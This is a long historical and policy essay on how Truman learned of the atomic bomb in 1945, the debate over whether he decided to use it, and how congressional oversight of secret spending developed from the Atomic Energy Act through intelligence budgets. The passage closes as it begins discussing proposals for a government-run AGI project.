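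Tom Evans, a Kansas City businessman who had managed Truman's vice-presidential campaign, remembered it differently. In *Tom L. Evans Oral History Interview, June 13, 1963* (Evans, 1963), he said that several men connected with the University of Chicago, where the project had a laboratory, visited him in the spring of 1945. They felt sure that the new president knew nothing about their work and wanted Evans to get them a hearing. Evans went to Washington and had been explaining for about three minutes when Truman stopped him and said, "Well, I know about it."

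Evans later asked Truman how he had known. Truman reminded him that newspapers had once printed pictures of Truman and Roosevelt in their shirtsleeves, and said the two had been talking about the bomb. By Evans's account, Roosevelt had told Truman how much money the project had spent but not the full details.

The dates in this story are inconsistent. Evans placed the conversation between the inauguration and Roosevelt's last trip to Warm Springs, Georgia. But the well-known photographs of the two men in shirtsleeves come from a lunch on the White House lawn in August 1944, when Truman was only a candidate. Evans also put the scientists' visit after Truman's birthday on May 8. Stimson and Groves had already briefed Truman by then, so he would have known about the project whether or not Roosevelt had told him. Fuchs, the interviewer, pointed out that the story contradicted the accepted one,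 but Evans stood by it.

Evans was recalling, 18 years later, what Truman had told him about a conversation with Roosevelt. Roosevelt may well have hinted at the bomb over lunch. But even if he mentioned the cost, Truman had seen no reports, met none of the people in charge and heard none of the arguments about what to do with the weapon.

### From the swearing-in to April 25

Roosevelt died on the afternoon of April 12. Truman took the oath that evening and held a short cabinet meeting. According to *American Arsenal*, Stimson waited for the others to leave and then told Truman that the government was developing a new explosive of almost unbelievable destructive power. He does not seem to have said much more.

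James Byrnes was the next to tell Truman about the bomb. *American Arsenal* dates his first account to the following day, while Bernstein places it in Truman's first weeks. Byrnes told him that the bomb might let the United States "dictate our own terms" once the fighting was over. In early March, Byrnes had warned Roosevelt about the project, apparently because he suspected it was a boondoggle. He had since left his government post, so for a time Truman's fullest information about the bomb may have come from a private citizen.

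On April 24, Stimson (1945) asked Truman to meet as soon as possible about "a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Secretary of War Henry Stimson to President Harry S. Truman*, quoted in the popular history *Activation*). Truman saw him at noon the next day. Groves arrived five minutes later through the back door so that reporters would not see him.

### Three pages and twenty-three

Stimson brought a three-page memorandum and Groves a 23-page one. In his notes on the documents behind *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), the historian Alex Wellerstein puts the meeting at no more than 45 minutes, which left less than two minutes a page for reading and discussion.

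Groves recalled more than a decade later that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Stimson replied that they could not be more concise because the project was big. Groves's memory was often self-serving, but he had no obvious reason to invent this. Wellerstein finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much unfamiliar material in the time.

Stimson's memorandum opened by predicting that within four months the United States would probably have finished "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history", and that one bomb could destroy a whole city. He warned that the American monopoly would not last and that unchecked use of such weapons might completely destroy modern civilization. He argued that the United States, having made the bomb, bore a moral responsibility for any disaster that followed. He expected that whether to share it with other countries,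 and on what terms, would become a primary question of foreign policy.

Groves explained the separation of uranium, the reactors at Hanford and the two bomb designs. One design fired a piece of uranium into another, like a gun, and the other used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. He also covered the sites, the ore supply, the agreements with Britain, foreign spying, patents and money.

Groves reported that the project had spent $1.493 billion by March 31. He expected the total to reach $1.95 billion by the end of June and, if the war went on, $2.842 billion by the middle of 1946. He admitted that the work had been too novel for "even reasonable estimates in advance". These figures would have interested the old Truman Committee, but to Groves's relief, Truman, its former chairman, "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent."

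The project's estimate for fiscal 1946 alone was $892 million, and nobody had yet asked Congress for that money under the project's name. Truman may have thought that most of the project's money had already been spent and that he now had to decide what to do with the result.

Groves's report also covered Congress. It named the seven legislators whom Roosevelt had allowed officials to inform, which matches other accounts of the 1944 briefings. Groves wrote that when other members received questions from constituents, they had been "most cooperative" in accepting that security prevented an answer, in every case he knew of. The report did not mention that two months earlier, in a meeting with Groves in John Taber's office, Albert Engel had threatened to demand an investigation. Truman might have recognized Engel's concern, having once asked about Pasco himself.

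### How much was left to decide

Groves told Truman that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan." The Air Force had trained a special group to deliver the bomb, and its first members were about to leave for their overseas base. The first gun-type bomb would be ready around August 1, and the Army did not plan to test it beforehand. Scientific difficulties had delayed the plutonium bomb. Its test was due in early July, and bombs were expected to be available from late August.

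Groves also reported that Germany no longer appeared to have any chance of using an atomic bomb in the war, and that, as far as anyone knew, Japan had none either. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for the project's speed and secrecy. That reason had gone by the time Truman heard the case for the bomb, but the schedule had not changed.

The target cities had not yet been chosen. The committee that picked them first met on April 27, two days after the briefing, and by mid-May it had put Kyoto, the old imperial capital, at the top of its list.

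In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had promised that neither country would use the bomb against a third country or share information about it with anyone else without the other's consent. In 1944 they set up a joint trust with $25 million to buy uranium and thorium abroad, and Groves chaired the American side. Groves assured Truman that a careful study of the Constitution and court decisions supported a president's power to make such a deal.

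Truman also inherited a policy of telling the Soviet Union nothing, although Soviet agents had been trying to get information since early 1943. Roosevelt had not entirely made up his mind about this policy. He and Stimson agreed at their last meeting, on March 15, that he would have to choose between continued secrecy and some form of international control, but he died without choosing.

Roosevelt had also signed an agreement with Churchill at Hyde Park in September 1944. It stated that the two countries "might perhaps, after mature consideration" drop the bomb on Japan, and that they should warn the Japanese to expect more such attacks until they surrendered. According to Bernstein, someone in Washington misfiled the American copy because of its code name, "Tube Alloys", and American officials learned the terms only in late June 1945, when the British sent another copy. There is no sign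 that anyone remarked on the hesitant wording even then.

The project's security rules made this sort of gap more likely. Groves wrote that Stimson and Marshall delivered progress reports to Roosevelt by hand and then returned them to Groves, to keep them all in one place. Truman therefore had to learn the project's history from the people who ran it rather than from papers Roosevelt left behind.

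At the April 25 meeting, Truman agreed to a committee, which became known as the Interim Committee, to advise on atomic policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and Byrnes. Gosling describes the committee's job as including the "proper use" of the bomb in wartime. Bernstein found nothing in Stimson's invitation to the members about whether to use the bomb at all, and argues that they took its use for granted.

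They came closest to the question over lunch on May 31, when the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested a demonstration. Others objected that the bomb might fail or that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area. The group dropped the idea and favored a strike without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

On June 6 Stimson told Truman that the committee advised keeping the bomb secret until the Army had used it on Japan, and using it without warning and as soon as possible. If the Soviets raised the subject at the coming summit near Berlin, Truman would stall.

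### Whether Truman decided at all

Truman wrote in his memoirs that the final choice of where and when to use the bomb "was up to me". The Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note* reproduces the passage.

Stimson (1947) gave the fullest early version of this account in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, an article for Harper's Magazine. He wrote it after Conant, worried by growing criticism of the bombings, urged him to respond. Stimson called the decision to use the bomb one of the gravest the government had made in recent years, and he presented the bomb as the alternative to an invasion that could have caused a million American casualties.

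Later historians argued about Truman's motives. The Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory* contrasts Herbert Feis, who wrote in 1961 that Truman wanted to end the war quickly and save American lives, with Gar Alperovitz, who in 1965 treated relations with the Soviet Union as central. Both wrote as though Truman had chosen to drop the bomb, though they disagreed about why. Politicians also described it as his choice. Kuznick, in *The Decision to Risk the Future*, quotes President George H. W. Bush, who in 1991 praised Truman's "tough calculating decision".

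Wellerstein disputes this account. He thinks Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb, and that the one major choice Truman did make rested on a misunderstanding. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, a January 2026 review, quotes the book's description of the project as "essentially self-sustaining" and neither seeking nor needing Truman's input.

Truman did make one choice, which was to spare Kyoto. Stimson had told Groves at the end of May that he did not want the city bombed, but Groves kept trying to change his mind. On July 24, at the Potsdam summit, Stimson asked Truman to back him, and Truman agreed emphatically. Stimson's diary records the argument that, in the long run, destroying Kyoto would embitter the Japanese and might push them toward the Soviet Union.

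Truman wrote in his own note the next day that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children. He added that the target would be "a purely military one." The target list consisted of four cities, with Hiroshima first. Wellerstein concludes that Stimson had overstated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima, and that Truman came away believing he had chosen a military base over a city.

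Wellerstein also argues that Truman did not expect a second bomb so soon. A telegram that Stimson showed him on July 24 gave dates of about August 6 for the first bomb "of tested type" and about August 24 for the second. Those dates covered only the plutonium design, and the uranium bomb would be ready at almost the same time as the first plutonium bomb. Groves's April report would not have made this clear, because it gave late August as the date for the plutonium bombs. Truman could have read both documents in full and still have been surprised when the Army bombed Nagasaki on August 9, three days after Hiroshima.

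*What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein's summary of his own book, dates Truman's discovery that Hiroshima was a city to August 8, when the Nagasaki mission was already under way. Drafts of a speech that Truman gave the next day still called Hiroshima purely a military base. On August 10, Groves (1945) reported in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* that another bomb might be ready by August 17 or 18. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told the cabinet he had stopped the atomic bombing because he could not bear to wipe out another 100,000 people, including "all those kids", according to the diary of Henry Wallace, then Secretary of Commerce. Wellerstein calls the halt Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb.

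Wellerstein's argument that Truman did not decide to use the bomb is the stronger half of his case. Bernstein had made a large part of this argument fifty years earlier. He found that Truman, Stimson and Groves discussed the Soviet Union and postwar policy on April 25, but assumed the Army would use the bomb and never asked whether it should.

Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, asks exactly when Truman decided to use the bomb and finds that the closest thing to a presidential directive is a July 25 order from Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, to the Air Force commander. In William Thomas's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein said he had seen no contemporary evidence that Truman saw that order, though most historians assume he did. Stimson and Marshall approved the order.

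Truman may not have approved the July test in New Mexico either. In *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, Anders (1988) looked for evidence that he had and concluded that the Army may have gone ahead without any presidential action. The telegrams Stimson and Truman exchanged at the end of July were about the public statement announcing the bombing, according to an article in the National Archives magazine *Prologue*.

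Groves described Truman's role as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans." In an interview from about the same period as his memoir, Groves (1963) also said that the use of the bomb was for the president to decide. The two remarks are compatible. Truman had the authority to stop the bombing, as he showed on August 10, though nobody asked him to use it before then. Letting the plan go ahead was still a decision of a sort, and he was responsible for it.

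Defenders of the older view can point out that Truman had information of his own. History News Network's *Why Another Book on Hiroshima?* cites research by D. M. Giangreco showing that senior officials commonly used very high estimates of invasion casualties and shared at least some of them with Truman. His daughter Margaret wrote that he had been wrestling with the bomb almost continuously since April. If so, he had good reasons to let the plan continue and may have thought hard about them. Even then, he may not have compared the bomb with other options, because there is little sign that anyone laid them out for him.

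The claim that Truman misunderstood the target is harder to prove. Stimson had written in his April memorandum that one bomb could destroy a whole city. On June 6, when Stimson passed on the committee's advice, he said he feared that the Air Force might bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon "would not have a fair background to show its strength." According to Stimson's diary, Truman laughed and said he understood. That reply is hard to explain if Truman was picturing a naval base.

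Truman could have believed both things at different times. In May, Stimson had written to him that he wanted to keep the Air Force to precision bombing as far as possible, which may have made a military target easier to imagine. Or Truman may have written the July note to reassure himself, or with later readers in mind. Wellerstein considered whether the note was misleading and thought it more sensible to take Truman at his word. He calls his account an interpretation and does not expect it to be final. Ross, who finds the book among the most compelling in a crowded field, accepts this part and complains mainly that the book covers the years from 1945 to 1950 less thoroughly.

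### What an earlier briefing could have changed

Roosevelt's officials had assumed since at least 1942 that the Army would use the bomb, and they would have assumed it under a better-informed successor too. Truman's ignorance did not set the schedule or create the policy of excluding the Soviets. If Roosevelt had died three months sooner, Wallace, who had followed the bomb program since 1941, would have become president. But Wallace had approved the program's expansion and had not become a critic of it despite knowing about it for years. He might have handled the summer of 1945 differently, though nobody can say how.

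If Truman misunderstood the facts about Hiroshima, how little he was told as vice president does not explain it. By the end of July, he had known about the bomb for three months and had discussed it with Stimson several times. He did not ask how many people lived in the target cities, and it seems that nobody told him, though a one-page list of the populations would have cleared up any misunderstanding.

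The late briefing made Truman more dependent on the people he had inherited. Bernstein argues that Truman was legally free to reverse Roosevelt's policies but lacked the confidence to do so, and that he wanted above all to be faithful to a president he admired. He had no view of his own about the bomb and little time to form one. Hiroshima was bombed only 103 days after the briefing, and the German surrender and the Potsdam summit took place in between. Hamby, in *Truman and the Bomb*, writes that the bomb stayed at the back of Truman's mind until the test in July.

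Truman also lost the chance to ask Roosevelt what he intended. During their 82 days together as president and vice president, Roosevelt could have told him about the Hyde Park paper and about the choice between secrecy and international control, which Roosevelt was still putting off. After April 12, Truman was trying to carry out wishes that Roosevelt had never explained to him, and he had to rely on advisers who did not know all of them.

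Truman's years as an investigator do not seem to have made him more open with Congress. He continued Roosevelt's practice of concealing the partnership with Britain and, according to Bernstein, was careful to hide even its extent.

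## 1945 to 2023: how secret spending came under legal rules

Most members of Congress learned on August 6, 1945, that they had funded an atomic bomb. Truman was sailing home from Potsdam on the cruiser Augusta when the news came out at 11 a.m. Washington time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”* (2006). In his statement, he said the country had spent two billion dollars on "the greatest scientific gamble in history" and won.

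The War Department published a longer statement the same day. In *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, Stimson (1945) wrote that Congress had accepted his and General Marshall's assurances that the money was essential to national security, and that he was confident it would agree "that its faith was not a mistake". This fairly described the seven leaders he had briefed, but it was less accurate for members who had voted for "Expediting Production" without hearing that it contained anything unusual.

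Stimson also conceded that Congress had been unable to "keep a close check" on the project's $1.95 billion. He wrote that, as a substitute, highly qualified scientists and industrial leaders had reviewed the key scientific work from time to time. These reviewers could judge whether the physics justified another plant, but Stimson did not name them or suggest that any had reported to Congress.

Stimson's figure matches Groves's April forecast but is more than the Army had spent by October, so it probably includes money set aside for the project but not yet spent.

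Members of Congress had little to gain by complaining, since the bomb had worked and Japan surrendered the following week. When Senator Tydings told his story in 1947 about a committee that asked only whether a billion dollars would be enough, he did not present it as a grievance. The legislation of 1946 is better evidence of what members thought of the wartime arrangement, because it gave Congress a legal right to the kind of information Stimson had shared with a few members as a favor.

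### Writing the atomic energy law

The executive branch drafted its own bill first, through the Interim Committee, which had no sitting legislator among its eight members. The committee's draft became the May-Johnson bill, named after its House and Senate sponsors. According to Gosling, Truman urged Congress on October 3, 1945, to pass it quickly. Groves, Bush and Conant testified in the House that the proposed atomic commission needed its sweeping powers. Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge objected to the bill, largely because they feared the Army would keep control of their research.

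The Senate created its own special committee under Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, and its hearings began on November 27 (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). The committee was told to investigate the "development, use, and control of atomic energy", which directed it toward future policy and away from how the Army had obtained its money. Most members also had to start with the basics. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Regulating Nuclear Technology* states that Congress did not understand the power of atomic weapons before August 1945, which was true of nearly everyone except the seven members who had heard about it.

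Groves told the senators that he wanted to keep making bombs until the world had a workable system of control. Time reported that he estimated the cost at $500 million a year, a figure senators could now debate openly.

In February 1946, Groves also told the committee that all of the project's security measures had followed written and oral instructions from Roosevelt and "very pointed verbal instructions" from Marshall. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, quotes this testimony and remarks that it would be interesting to know what the written instructions contained. The senators could ask to see them, but Roosevelt had died, so they could not ask him whether he had meant to exclude nearly all of Congress.

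Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It moved the bomb program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, and kept most of the wartime secrecy. The act designated information about making bombs as "Restricted Data". According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, it was the first American statute to set up a program for restricting information.

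The history also traces the wartime secrecy rules in part to Bush's civilian research committee. In 1940, the committee strictly limited who could know what, partly to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Its secretary later concluded that the committee had probably carried the practice too far.

Some members disliked giving a commission so much secret power. According to Power Magazine, Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, told the House that members were "torn" between distaste for the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security without it. Congress responded by giving some of its own members access to the secrets.

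### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The new committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. It was the only congressional committee established by statute rather than by House and Senate rules. Its job was to make "continuing studies" of the commission's work and of atomic energy in general, and it could hire its own staff. It had exclusive jurisdiction, so both chambers sent it every bill on the subject.

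The 1946 act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. During the war, Truman had come across Hanford by chance, and Rayburn had heard about the bomb only after the Army had started building the plants. The commission now had to volunteer information to Congress while decisions were still open.

The committee used its right, and the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* says the committee demanded information and attention from the executive branch in a way that "arguably has no equivalent today".

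In 1949, even the chairman of the Joint Committee, McMahon, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. He had just become chairman, but he had belonged to the committee since it began. In a speech that year, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, he asked whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Legislators who do not know the size of an arsenal cannot easily decide whether to pay for a larger one, and McMahon thought the issue went to the heart of democratic government.

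Members of Congress later tried to learn the number, types and locations of atomic weapons. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *To the Grave* describes them discussing how to protect the information once they had it. They considered posting guards at the Capitol, perhaps with walkie-talkies hidden in their neckties, but balked at the $50,000 cost. Secretary of Defense George Marshall had refused an earlier request. In 1944, he had helped win over the House leaders by telling them about the bomb in person.

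A gap in the law may have made it easier for Marshall to refuse. The members were asking the Defense Department for information, but the 1946 act required only the Atomic Energy Commission to provide it. Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department in 1954.

Officials' fear of leaks was reasonable, but leaks could also start outside Congress. The program had told seven legislators its purpose. Its own investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of people passing on classified information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most seem to have been careless talk.

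### From watchdog to promoter

Critics came to see the Joint Committee as a promoter of the program it was supposed to check, and a good deal of evidence supports them. Late in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, McMahon pressed Truman to build a hydrogen bomb. Committee members also championed a nuclear-powered bomber. That project cost about $1 billion before President Kennedy canceled it in 1961, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

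The committee's design encouraged this. Legislators who were enthusiastic about atomic energy had the most reason to seek a seat, and their influence grew with the program. The committee had exclusive jurisdiction, so no other committee could compete with it. Secrecy made the problem worse because skeptics outside the committee could not get the facts they needed to challenge it.

In 1957 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held long public hearings on radioactive fallout, which informed Americans about dangers of nuclear tests that the Atomic Energy Commission had been slow to publicize. The committee also knew far more about costs and plans than Truman's investigators had known about Hanford. But its members often wanted the program to grow faster, and better information did not change that.

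In the 1970s, many members of Congress still felt inadequately informed about nuclear weapons, according to a White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Craig Hosmer of California, a senior Republican on the Joint Committee, supported a bill that would have the committee report to all members every year. Almost thirty years after the committee was created, the number of legislators who knew about the bomb program had grown from seven to eighteen, plus staff. The other members had to trust them, much as they had trusted Rayburn.

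Congress abolished the committee in 1977. According to the text printed by the U.S. Congress, the law transferred the right to be "fully and currently informed" to whichever committees oversaw the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian safety regulator. The duty to inform them is still in force and appears in Counsel Stack's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees*.

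The idea of a single powerful committee outlasted the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. People who wanted a joint committee on intelligence often cited it as their model, as the Congressional Research Service (2007) noted. They wanted the same access to information, but their committee would also have had the same weakness, because few outsiders can correct a committee that has sole control of a secret subject.

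### The CIA Act of 1949

Congress instead legalized hidden spending on intelligence. It created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 and passed the CIA Act in 1949 to govern how the agency would get and spend its money.

Congress votes money to another department, such as the Air Force, under an ordinary heading. The act lets the department transfer some of it to the CIA with the approval of the president's budget office. The usual laws against moving money between appropriations do not apply, nor do the limits on the original appropriation. The CIA can then spend the money without following the ordinary rules on government spending. For confidential purposes, the director signs a certificate for the amount, which the auditors must accept as a sufficient voucher.

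Wartime officials did not have these powers on that scale. When Patterson wanted to move money into "Expediting Production" in 1945, he had to ask a House subcommittee, which gave its members a chance to ask questions. The CIA Act removed the need for such a request.

The certificate was an old device, but Congress had publicly set the size of earlier secret funds. The 1949 act allowed the total to be kept secret as well as the details.

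The law was public, so Congress knew it was agreeing to secret budgets. Almost nobody in 1944 could have guessed that a bill might include money for the bomb. A member who voted for an Air Force bill in the 1950s could know that some of the money might go to the CIA, but had no way to tell how much or which heading it came from.

For the next twenty-five years, a few senior members of the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees oversaw the CIA informally and were not eager to ask questions. In 1956 the Senate debated creating a joint committee on intelligence, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts, who already received CIA briefings, told his colleagues that the agency was willing to talk but senators were reluctant to ask, and that there were things he would rather not know. The Senate rejected the proposal.

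The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined some of the CIA's work for a few years but gave up in the early 1960s because it could not get enough access. Decades later, the Congressional Research Service was still listing proposals to clarify and expand the office's authority over the CIA.

### A taxpayer goes to court

William Richardson, a Pennsylvania taxpayer, sued to find out what the CIA spent, which the Treasury's published accounts did not show. He argued that the secrecy provisions of the CIA Act violated the Constitution's requirement of a regular public account.

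The Supreme Court ruled against him in *United States v. Richardson* in 1974, by five votes to four. It held that Richardson had no standing, or right to bring the case. A person must have suffered a specific injury to sue in federal court, and Richardson shared his complaint with every other taxpayer. The Court therefore did not decide whether a secret budget satisfies the Constitution.

Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the majority opinion, acknowledged that if Richardson could not sue, perhaps nobody could. Burger thought this supported the view that the Constitution leaves the subject to "the surveillance of Congress" and, in the end, to voters. The dissenters thought that the government owed the public an account, and that a citizen who was refused one had suffered a real injury.

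A practical weakness of Burger's answer is that voters cannot easily punish a representative for approving too much secret spending if they do not know how much it was. Legislators outside the relevant committees have a milder version of the same problem. The decision left enforcement to Congress when its supervision of the CIA still consisted mostly of informal talks with a few senior members.

### The intelligence committees

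In late 1974, newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. A law passed that December required the president to approve each covert action personally and report it to Congress. A Senate investigation under Frank Church of Idaho went on to document assassination plots and illegal mail opening. The Senate responded by setting up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

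A 1980 law required the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant ones they were planning. Congress took the phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Since 1985, agencies have generally been allowed to spend money on intelligence only if Congress has specifically authorized that spending.

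Congress gives this permission in an annual intelligence authorization act, which has a public text and a classified schedule of amounts. For fiscal 2026, it passed the act as one division of a much larger defense bill, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. The secret money is still in a large bill, much as in 1944, but members can now see from the public text that there is a secret part. The House committee has also let other members read its classified material in a secure room.

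### The Gang of Eight

Covert actions are secret operations to influence events abroad without revealing the American role. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", the president may inform eight members of Congress about a covert action instead of the full intelligence committees. This group, known as the Gang of Eight, consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

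Half of this list matches Stimson's. In 1944, he and his colleagues briefed Rayburn, Martin, Barkley and White, who held the same four leadership posts. Stimson also included two senators who handled the Army's budget. The modern list has intelligence specialists in that role, who should know more about their subject than Senator Thomas knew about fission.

Congress has tightened the exception twice. In January 1986, President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. Members learned about the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. A 1991 law then required the president to approve covert actions in writing and barred approvals after the fact. It still allowed a president to delay notice to Congress in rare cases, as long as the notice came "in a timely fashion".

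A 2010 law requires the president to tell the other committee members that a limited briefing has taken place and to describe its subject in general terms. The president must also explain the limit in writing and, after 180 days, either open the matter to the full committees or explain why the limit should continue. In 1944, by contrast, the leaders had promised to keep their colleagues from asking about the money at all.

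The rules on covert action would not have covered the Manhattan Project, because building a weapon in the United States is not a covert action. Congress wrote separate rules for secret weapons.

### Special access programs

A special access program is a classified program that limits who may know about it more tightly than ordinary secrecy rules do. The Defense Department ran more of these programs in the 1980s, including the one for the first stealth aircraft, and many members of Congress felt they had lost track of the cost. In 1987 Congress passed what is now section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code.

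The section requires the Secretary of Defense to report every year to the Armed Services Committees and defense appropriations subcommittees of both chambers. The report gives the total requested for special access programs. For each program, it describes the work, the main milestones, the cost to date and the estimated total cost. The department may not start a new program until it has notified these panels and waited 30 days.

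The secretary can waive part of this requirement case by case, leaving information out of the report if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the reason for withholding it, to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four panels. Eight legislators therefore hear about the most secret weapons programs, roughly as many as knew about the bomb.

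If the section had applied to the Manhattan Project, its largest effect would have been on when Congress was told. Stimson would have had to notify Congress before the Army started work in 1942, when the program was still small and Bush's group could have slowed down or dropped a method. He would have had to include the leaders of the House subcommittee that scrutinized Army spending, whom he in fact passed over in favor of the party leaders. The legislators he notified would also have received updated costs every year, which nobody had promised Rayburn.

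Eight legislators would still have had to judge a project they could discuss with hardly anyone. Section 119 does not entitle them to consult a scientist of their own. They might simply have trusted the officials who asked, as the leaders did in 1944.

A legal right to a briefing also does not guarantee a useful one. Edmondson told Statecraft that members were very angry after briefings on the 2020 American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, because they felt that defense officials had withheld information and patronized them. Senator Mike Lee of Utah went straight to the television cameras and described his questions and the answers he received, without revealing classified details. Members of a small group briefed on a secret program could hardly complain in public like that, since even confirming that the program existed might break the rules.

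If officials break the law and tell nobody, Congress has few ways to find out. It can cut a program's funding only if it knows the program exists. After *Richardson*, ordinary taxpayers cannot challenge the spending in court. As they did during the war, members of Congress depend partly on leaks, constituents' letters and officials who decide to talk.

### Did the black budget begin in 1944?

In his book *Blank Check*, which Edmondson summarized for Statecraft, Tim Weiner argues that the practice of hiding spending in the budget dates from 1944. The "Expediting Production" item hid one project, but during the Cold War the government came to hide many activities under many headings. Weiner writes that the Air Force used much of its own budget to conceal them.

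The item resembles a modern black budget because it sat under a real heading that also paid for ordinary work. The closed sessions that Patterson described to Stimson add to the resemblance, since today some appropriators regularly know that a heading contains something secret while most of their colleagues do not.

The 1944 date is harder to defend. The Army had been paying for the bomb from its construction appropriation since 1942, and that money was at least as well hidden. If a black budget means money kept secret from most legislators, the bomb had one about two years before the 1944 bill. The 1944 item was new because congressional leaders knew about it and helped.

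The CIA's budget also had precedents other than the Manhattan Project. Its certificates came from older presidential and military secret funds. The State, War and Navy Departments funded the agency's immediate predecessor, set up in 1946, and the 1949 act gave that sort of arrangement a permanent legal basis. The Manhattan Project's managers had worked within broad wording Congress had already passed, whereas the CIA received a standing exemption from the rules. Congress could have written much the same act in 1949 even if the Manhattan Project had never happened.

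The Federation of American Scientists makes a more modest claim than Weiner, that the project "established the template" for later secret programs. Its list of practices includes black budgets, cover stories for secret sites and telling Congress as little as possible. This claim is easier to accept because it does not require the bomb to have been first. The project showed that the government could hide two billion dollars in the Army's accounts and that Congress would not punish anyone for it.

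### What the public can see

For most of the Cold War, the government did not publish even the total intelligence budget. It declassified the total for fiscal 1997 and then the total for fiscal 1998, which was $26.7 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Regular publication began only in 2007, when Congress acted on a recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. The Director of National Intelligence must now publish the total for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA and the other national agencies, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, from the director's office (ODNI), lists the figures.

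A separate Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. No statute requires the Secretary of Defense to publish the program's total budget, but the department has chosen to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the national program for fiscal 2025, including supplemental funds, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The military program received $27.8 billion, bringing the total to $101.1 billion. For fiscal 2026, the military total rose to $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). That was $2.7 billion less than the department had requested.

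The president requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2026. The request for fiscal 2027 was also $81.9 billion, rounded to the nearest hundred million, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

The government publishes almost nothing about how these totals break down. One exception is the account for central management of the intelligence agencies. It received $629.1 million for fiscal 2026, according to OpenOMB's *Intelligence Community Management Account*, less than 1 percent of the request for the national program. Most of the rest is spread through the Defense Department's budget under other headings.

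The totals also leave out much secret spending. Money spent on a new weapon in a special access program counts as intelligence spending only if the weapon serves an intelligence purpose, so a modern Manhattan Project might not appear in either total. The public would depend on the legislators in the table below to oversee it.

| Who must be told | What they must be told | When |
|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, including significant planned ones and covert actions | "Fully and currently" |
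| Gang of Eight | Covert actions that the president considers too sensitive for the full committees | In place of full committee notice. The other members get a general description, and the president must review the limit after 180 days. |
| Armed Services Committees and defense appropriations subcommittees | The purpose, milestones, past cost and expected cost of each special access program | Every year, and 30 days before a new program starts |
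| Chairs and senior minority members of those four panels | Special access information that the Secretary of Defense has withheld from the full panels, with the reason | Whenever the secretary uses the waiver |
| Committees overseeing the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The activities of both bodies | "Fully and currently" |
| The public, by law | Total appropriated for the National Intelligence Program ($73.3 billion for fiscal 2025) | Within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year |
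| The public, by the Defense Department's choice | Total appropriated for the Military Intelligence Program ($30.9 billion for fiscal 2026) | Once a year in practice |

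## 2024 to 2026: proposals for a national AGI project, and whether one could be hidden

Since 2024, several writers and officials have called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Some want the government to build AGI. Others want it to use AI for research, or invoke the name mainly for its appeal. Only a program to build AGI would raise secrecy problems like those of the wartime bomb project.

### Proposals to build AGI

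The best-known case for a national AGI project is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He expected the last stage of development to take place "somewhere in a SCIF", a secure room for handling classified information. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the AI companies would work with the government much as defense contractors do.

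He described a secret laboratory inside a publicly known program. He expected Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and it could hardly do that without knowing what the money was for.

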